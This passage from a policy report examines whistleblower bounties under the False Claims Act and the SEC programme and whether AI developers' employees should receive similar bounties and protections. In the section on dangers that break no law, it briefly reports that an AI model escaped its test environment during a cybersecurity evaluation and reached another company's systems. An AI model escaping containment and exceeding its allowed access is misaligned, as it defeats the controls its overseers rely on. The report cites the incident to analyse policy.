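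Jackson also lost her retaliation claim. The trial court found that she had not adequately alleged that she engaged in activity the False Claims Act protects, or that Ventavia knew she had. Campie's retaliation claim had survived in 2017, partly because he had threatened to go to the FDA and had complained that Gilead was breaking the rules to sell to the government. Molloy noted that quality staff face an extra difficulty, because reporting problems is their job and an employer may not realise that a lawsuit could follow. The act therefore gives weak protection against retaliation to a safety employee who reports a skipped procedure without mentioning fraud.

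### The constitutional challenge

Defendants have also argued that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. In *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, a Medicare fraud case that began in 2019, a Florida trial judge agreed in 2024. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States". According to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), the judge reasoned that relators are officers because they prosecute claims for the United States and exercise substantial enforcement power, yet nobody appoints them.

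On 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously overturned that ruling. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court did not consider relators officers, because an officer must hold a continuing position and a relator's role lasts for one case, belongs to one person and brings at most one payment. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant executive power.

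The appeals court sent two further questions back to the trial judge, about the clauses that vest executive power in the president and tell the president to take care that the laws are carried out. Challengers say that Congress can't hand part of this job to private people whom the president did not choose. Zafirov's side replies that relators are private parties pursuing a private interest. Defenders of the act also point to history, and the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen's *Ruling Reaffirms the False Claims Act does not violate the Appointments Clause* calls these private suits well established. The government's power to dismiss a suit, which hurt the Campies and Jackson, also helps the defence because it leaves the executive with a good deal of control.

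Every appeals court to decide whether qui tam suits are constitutional has upheld them, so they remain available in December 2026. But three Supreme Court justices have said the Court should consider the question or that the objections are substantial. Another appeals court is considering the same challenge in a case with a $1.64 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, though it has sent the parties to mediation.

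A ruling against relators would matter a great deal. The law firm Phelps Dunbar puts False Claims Act recoveries at $6.88 billion in fiscal 2025, including $5.34 billion from qui tam suits. Relators received $330 million, or about 6 percent of the qui tam total. That is below the statutory minimum of 15 percent, probably because the total includes judgments that companies have appealed and not yet paid.

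### Do bounties bring out more reports?

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 relators in drug industry fraud cases for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010). All said the money had not motivated them to join the lawsuit. They cited integrity, public safety, justice and protecting themselves from blame. Only six had set out to file a qui tam suit. Most of the others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had taken advice from friends and family.

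Of the 26 whistleblowers, 22 had worked inside the company they reported, and 18 of those said it had put pressure on them after they complained. Thirteen of the 26 described stress-related health problems. The 26 received awards ranging from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of about $3 million. Eckard's award was about 32 times that median. Most thought the money was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

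These interviews are good evidence of how reporting harms people, but weaker evidence of why they report. People who have received millions of dollars have a reason to say they did not do it for the money. The researchers also interviewed only relators whose cases had settled, so they could not ask anyone who had seen fraud and kept quiet because the reward was too uncertain.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Qui tam suits are common in health care, where the government is a major customer, but health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the bounty may not explain the whole gap.

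Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos dealt with this problem in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by using appeals court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. When the incentives rose, people filed more suits, the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak cases, those shares should have fallen. This is the best evidence of the three that bounties cause useful reports, but it measures how much fraud people expose, not how much companies commit.

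### How large should a bounty be?

Suppose an employee expects reporting to bring lost earnings and distress worth *c*, and the government has a probability *p* of recovering an amount *R*, of which the employee would receive a share *s*. Someone who cares only about money gains by reporting if *s × p × R* is greater than *c*.

Eckard's award was 22 percent of $436 million, so even a 1 percent chance of winning it was worth about $960,000. The Baxter employee's award was about $430,000, so a 10 percent chance of winning it was worth about $43,000, and few people would risk a career for that. A percentage bounty therefore gives people the least incentive to report when a company has broken a safety rule but has not yet caused a large loss, which is when a warning would be most useful.

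Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) models a trade-off in raising the share. A larger reward encourages honest employees to come forward but also makes it more tempting to report a violation that did not happen. The right reward depends on how much the employee stands to lose by reporting and on the risk of false reports. An agency that can easily check a claim, for example by inspecting a filter, can therefore offer more than one that must rely on the whistleblower's word.

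### The SEC programme and the main objections

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has run a much larger bounty programme since Congress authorised it in 2010. A person who sends in original information can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in a case with penalties above $1 million. Unlike a relator, the person cannot sue on the government's behalf if the agency does nothing.

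In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and awarded roughly $255 million to 47 people. That is one recipient for about every 530 tips, although the awards mostly relate to tips from earlier years. Two people submitted more than 14,000 of the tips, and without those tips the ratio is about one in 230.

Critics are right that bounties can attract many poor tips, at least when a tip takes almost no effort to send. The False Claims Act filters them better because a relator has to find a lawyer and file a complaint that describes the fraud in detail. An agency that takes tips directly needs enough staff to sort them itself.

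Most relators seem to have tried internal channels before going to the government, although companies also fear that employees will skip them. Eighteen of the 22 insiders in Kesselheim's study first tried to fix the problem inside the company, as did Eckard, Rostholder, Campie and Jackson. The SEC's rules encourage internal reporting by giving credit for it, and an employee who goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps the date of the internal report. The rules are stricter for compliance staff, who must usually wait 120 days after reporting internally before they qualify for an award.

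A bounty based on losses could also tempt someone to wait while the losses grow. Two rules reduce the temptation. The False Claims Act generally blocks a second relator from suing over the same facts, so anyone who waits may lose the award to a colleague who files first, and the SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay. Neither rule helps much if only one employee knows about the violation and can hide when they learned of it.

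The objection about moral motives is harder to settle. Feldman and Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), which surveyed more than 2,000 people about hypothetical misconduct, found that rewards can be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already feel strongly that the conduct is wrong, and make more difference when they don't. That might favour bounties for dull procedural failures over bounties for obvious dangers, but people may not act as they said they would in a survey when their jobs are at risk.

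The amounts paid are also unpredictable. The SEC awarded nearly $600 million in fiscal 2023, including $279 million to one person, but only about $60 million in fiscal 2025. Employees have to decide whether to report without knowing how much they might receive, and may wait several years to find out.

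## Whistleblower laws and bounty proposals for AI developers, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to disclose information about the company or criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even over facts already public.

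*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. OpenAI apologised after the press coverage and promised not to enforce the terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. Eckard didn't have this problem, because binding rules covered nearly everything she reported.

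Equity is a large part of pay at many AI companies, and employees often can't sell it until the company arranges a sale. This gives the companies unusual leverage over their staff, because they can threaten a critic's savings even after the critic has left. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Koch founded to support AI insiders, says the OpenAI dispute influenced both California's AI safety law and the main federal whistleblower bill.

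### The state laws

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, an account of how they test for and limit severe risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own framework.

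SB 53 bars employers from punishing employees for reporting a breach of the act or a danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk, but it pays no bounty. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out a software engineer who happens to learn that a colleague skipped a safety test.

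An older law may still protect that engineer. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers workers who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Since a large developer now breaks the law by departing from its framework, the section should cover a report that it skipped a promised test, but it would not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law.

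New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as a state whose whistleblower law covers more than reports of illegal conduct. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, lists whistleblower protections but no bounties in its summary of these state laws and the EU's AI Act.

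### The federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal law written for people who report AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay and compensation.

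The bill has no bounty. It also has no fine from which to pay one, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They support the bill but found several gaps in it:

- It protects reports of federal violations but not state ones, although most AI safety rules are state laws.
- It covers dangers only where the company failed to "appropriately respond", so an employer could point to almost any response as a defence.
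- It leaves out people who test a developer's models but work for an outside evaluation organisation.
- It doesn't say whether taking away someone's equity counts as retaliation.

The last gap matters most for someone in Kokotajlo's position. A court might read the bill to cover equity, but an employee would have to risk losing it before finding out.

The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a 50–46 vote failed to bring the Senate's defence bill to the floor. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, wrote in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's text. Senators would then not get to vote on the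 amendment, and the negotiators would have to add it themselves.

Other federal proposals have also focused more on protecting whistleblowers than on paying them. A June 2026 draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. It would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, whereas the state laws cap a company's liability at $1 million to $3 million.

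The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers a bounty of 10 to 30 percent of penalties for reporting export violations, such as smuggling advanced AI chips to China, but nothing for reporting other problems, such as a skipped safety test.

An employee might already be able to earn a bounty for reporting that an AI developer misled its investors, for example by claiming to have run safety tests it never ran. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that the SEC's bounty programme could apply to false claims about AI. But the SEC's current leadership had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026, and the agency could not act against a developer that skipped the tests without misleading investors.

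### Beri and Baker's case for AI bounties

Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) makes the most detailed argument for paying AI whistleblowers. They propose a government office that would receive tips about the AI industry, investigate them and pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical.

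Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent between an hour and a half and three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports. They give many results as ranges because the record was sometimes unclear.

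Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent suffered damage to their careers. At least 87 percent acted partly for moral reasons. Eight (27 percent) had some financial motive, and money could have been the sole motive for only one of them, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

Beri and Baker still recommend bounties. They argue that money mattered little in their cases partly because it was rarely on offer, since only four of the 30 people used a formal channel that could have paid them. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites the 27 percent against bounties, but it also makes the cases weak evidence about whether bounties work. The sample includes only people who reported successfully, most of them famous, so it leaves out anyone who kept quiet for lack of a reward. The argument for payment therefore depends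 mainly on economic models and on experiments by other researchers. The cases support protection from retaliation more directly, because at least 43 percent of the people feared retaliation before they reported.

Beri and Baker start from the SEC's bounty of 10 to 30 percent and suggest going higher for AI. They rely on Givati's model, in which the best reward also rises with the company's gain from breaking the law. Both that gain and the whistleblower's personal loss could be very large in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The bounty should still be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, an employee and a company could arrange a violation together and split the profit.

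Beri and Baker also answer two common objections. They argue that false tips do little damage if the office rarely acts on them, because a company that follows the rules can then still expect to avoid a fine. Rewards might weaken people's moral motives, but the experimental evidence conflicts, and they judge that the benefits outweigh this risk. They are more cautious about politics, because a very generous programme could give AI companies an excuse to resist audits, and they suggest that policymakers might introduce it gradually.

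AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI companies raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. They had no prospect of payment, which weakens the claim that insiders will report concerns only for money. But a journalist can't compel a company to hand over its test records, and a bounty might persuade some of these people to go to an agency that can.

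### Cidra and a frontier developer compared

Eckard's award depended on several conditions that had little to do with her own conduct, and a frontier developer in December 2026 only partly meets some of them.

| | Cidra | A frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding process rule | Federal manufacturing rules for all drug makers | Mostly the company's own safety framework, which California can enforce |
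| Inspector | The FDA, which had cited the plant since 1991 | Mostly outside auditors, with annual audits required in Illinois from 2028 |
| Government as buyer | Medicaid and other programmes paid for the drugs | Federal agencies buy AI services, but a safety breach must matter to the purchase |
| Large penalty | $750 million in total | $1 million to $3 million under the state laws |
| Records that prove a breach | Overdue investigations, failed tests and internal audits | Test results and release decisions, to compare with the published framework |

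*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. It also describes the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

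Until such standards exist, a bounty would have to rely mainly on rules the companies wrote for themselves. Similarly, GSK wrote the specifications in its own FDA applications, and the 2010 civil settlement concerned batches that fell short of them. If a safety framework commits the company to testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company releases one untested, an employee can prove the breach by comparing the framework with the test records.

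However, the FDA had to approve GSK's specifications before the company could sell the drug, and GSK could not then loosen them freely. A frontier developer can revise its framework, although California requires it to publish the change and give a reason. It can also promise only "appropriate" testing, and a failure to do that would be very hard to prove. Large bounties would give developers more reason to be vague, because every precise promise could create liability. A company's own framework can therefore serve as the standard for clear breaches, but lawmakers would need to set minimum requirements that apply however the framework is worded.

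The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one proposed federal framework for basing its whistleblower and liability provisions on "severe risk" without defining the term. Researchers also lack agreed methods for measuring some of the risks, including loss of control over an AI system. An inspector at Cidra could check whether an instrument had been calibrated, but an AI inspector who confirms that a company ran a test may have no accepted way to tell whether the test was any good.

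### Dangers that break no law

In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect the employee, because they might not have been able to name a law the company was breaking.

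The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to fill this gap, but a typical bounty can't. It pays the whistleblower a share of the company's penalty, such as 30 percent, and a company that has broken no law owes no penalty. Eckard would have had the same problem if good manufacturing practice had been only advice.

Congress could instead pay a fixed award from public funds for a warning that proved important. An official would then have to judge how serious a danger was without a rule for doing so, perhaps before anything had gone wrong. That seems workable for a flaw the agency can reproduce, such as a way out of a test environment, but it would work badly for a researcher's judgement, even a sound one, that a company is moving too fast. Protection from retaliation is more practical for warnings of that kind.

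### What an AI bounty might pay

The figures below are hypothetical except for Eckard's. They assume that a new law pays bounties from the AI fines, at the SEC's rates.

| Source of the money | Amount recovered | Share | Whistleblower receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million under the RAISE Act | $1 million | 10–30% | $100,000–$300,000 |
| A 30-day violation at the federal draft's maximum rate | $30 million | 10–30% | $3 million–$9 million |
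| A False Claims Act suit over $10 million of federal AI purchases | $30 million | 15–25% | $4.5 million–$7.5 million |
| Eckard's federal award | $436 million | 22% | $96 million |

A bounty from a single state fine would be too small for many AI employees. Someone with $2 million of equity at stake, as Kokotajlo had, would lose money by reporting even if the $300,000 bounty were certain. If the bounty were 30 percent of the penalty and the chance of success were one in ten, the penalty would have to be about $67 million for the expected bounty to cover the equity. A 30 percent bounty would match Eckard's award only if the penalty were $320 million, which a single violation would reach after 320 days at the federal draft's maximum rate.

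Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1 percent of their worldwide revenue for retaliating against a whistleblower. If lawmakers set the same maximum for safety violations, a company with annual revenue of $32 billion could owe up to $320 million. Raising the penalty would increase awards more than raising the whistleblower's share of it, since even all of a $1 million fine would be only about a hundredth of what Eckard received.

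The False Claims Act is the only route in the table that already exists. The example assumes that federal agencies bought $10 million of AI services under contracts that required certain safety tests, that the developer knowingly skipped them, and that the government joined the suit. If the government's loss is the full $10 million, tripling it gives $30 million. But a court might find that the services were still worth most of their price and set the loss much lower.

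A recent cybersecurity case is a close parallel. ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they had not met the cybersecurity requirements in their contracts with the US Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA (Smoak 2026, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*). A whistleblower started the case and, at the usual 15 to 25 percent of the settlement, would receive about $2 million to $3.3 million.

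Safety terms in a contract would also help a relator overcome the ruling against Rostholder, whose case failed because Medicare and Medicaid did not make payment depend on the manufacturing rules. Federal agencies could write such terms into their AI contracts without waiting for Congress to create a bounty. The agencies would still have to enforce the terms, because a developer would have a strong defence if an agency knew about skipped tests and kept paying.

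### Whether safety staff should qualify

Beri and Baker suggest that some people, such as auditors, might get smaller bounties because they already have good reasons to find and report violations. The SEC's 120-day wait for compliance staff and internal auditors is stricter, but they can go to the SEC sooner if they reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.

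Eckard's job at Cidra was to find faults, so a similar rule might well have applied to her. It would not have kept her from receiving the award, because she had been reporting internally for far longer than 120 days when she called the FDA. But if she had gone to the FDA in August 2002, when she first wanted GSK to stop the shipments, the waiting period could have disqualified her. The False Claims Act has no such rule for quality staff.

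Paying people like Eckard carries risks. A safety tester who could earn millions from a violation might report it late or contribute to it, and managers who feared this might keep testers away from sensitive results. But a tester's salary covers only finding problems and telling the company about them, not going to the government after the company has ignored the warnings. GSK dismissed Eckard even before she went to the government.

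An AI programme that copied the SEC's rule would also clash with California's law. SB 53 gives special protection to employees who manage safety risks, but the SEC's approach would make those employees wait 120 days. A developer could release a dangerous model well within that time. If lawmakers want a waiting period for safety staff, they should at least waive it when the public is in danger and the release is close. A smaller share makes more sense for outside auditors whose contracts already require them to report violations to a regulator.
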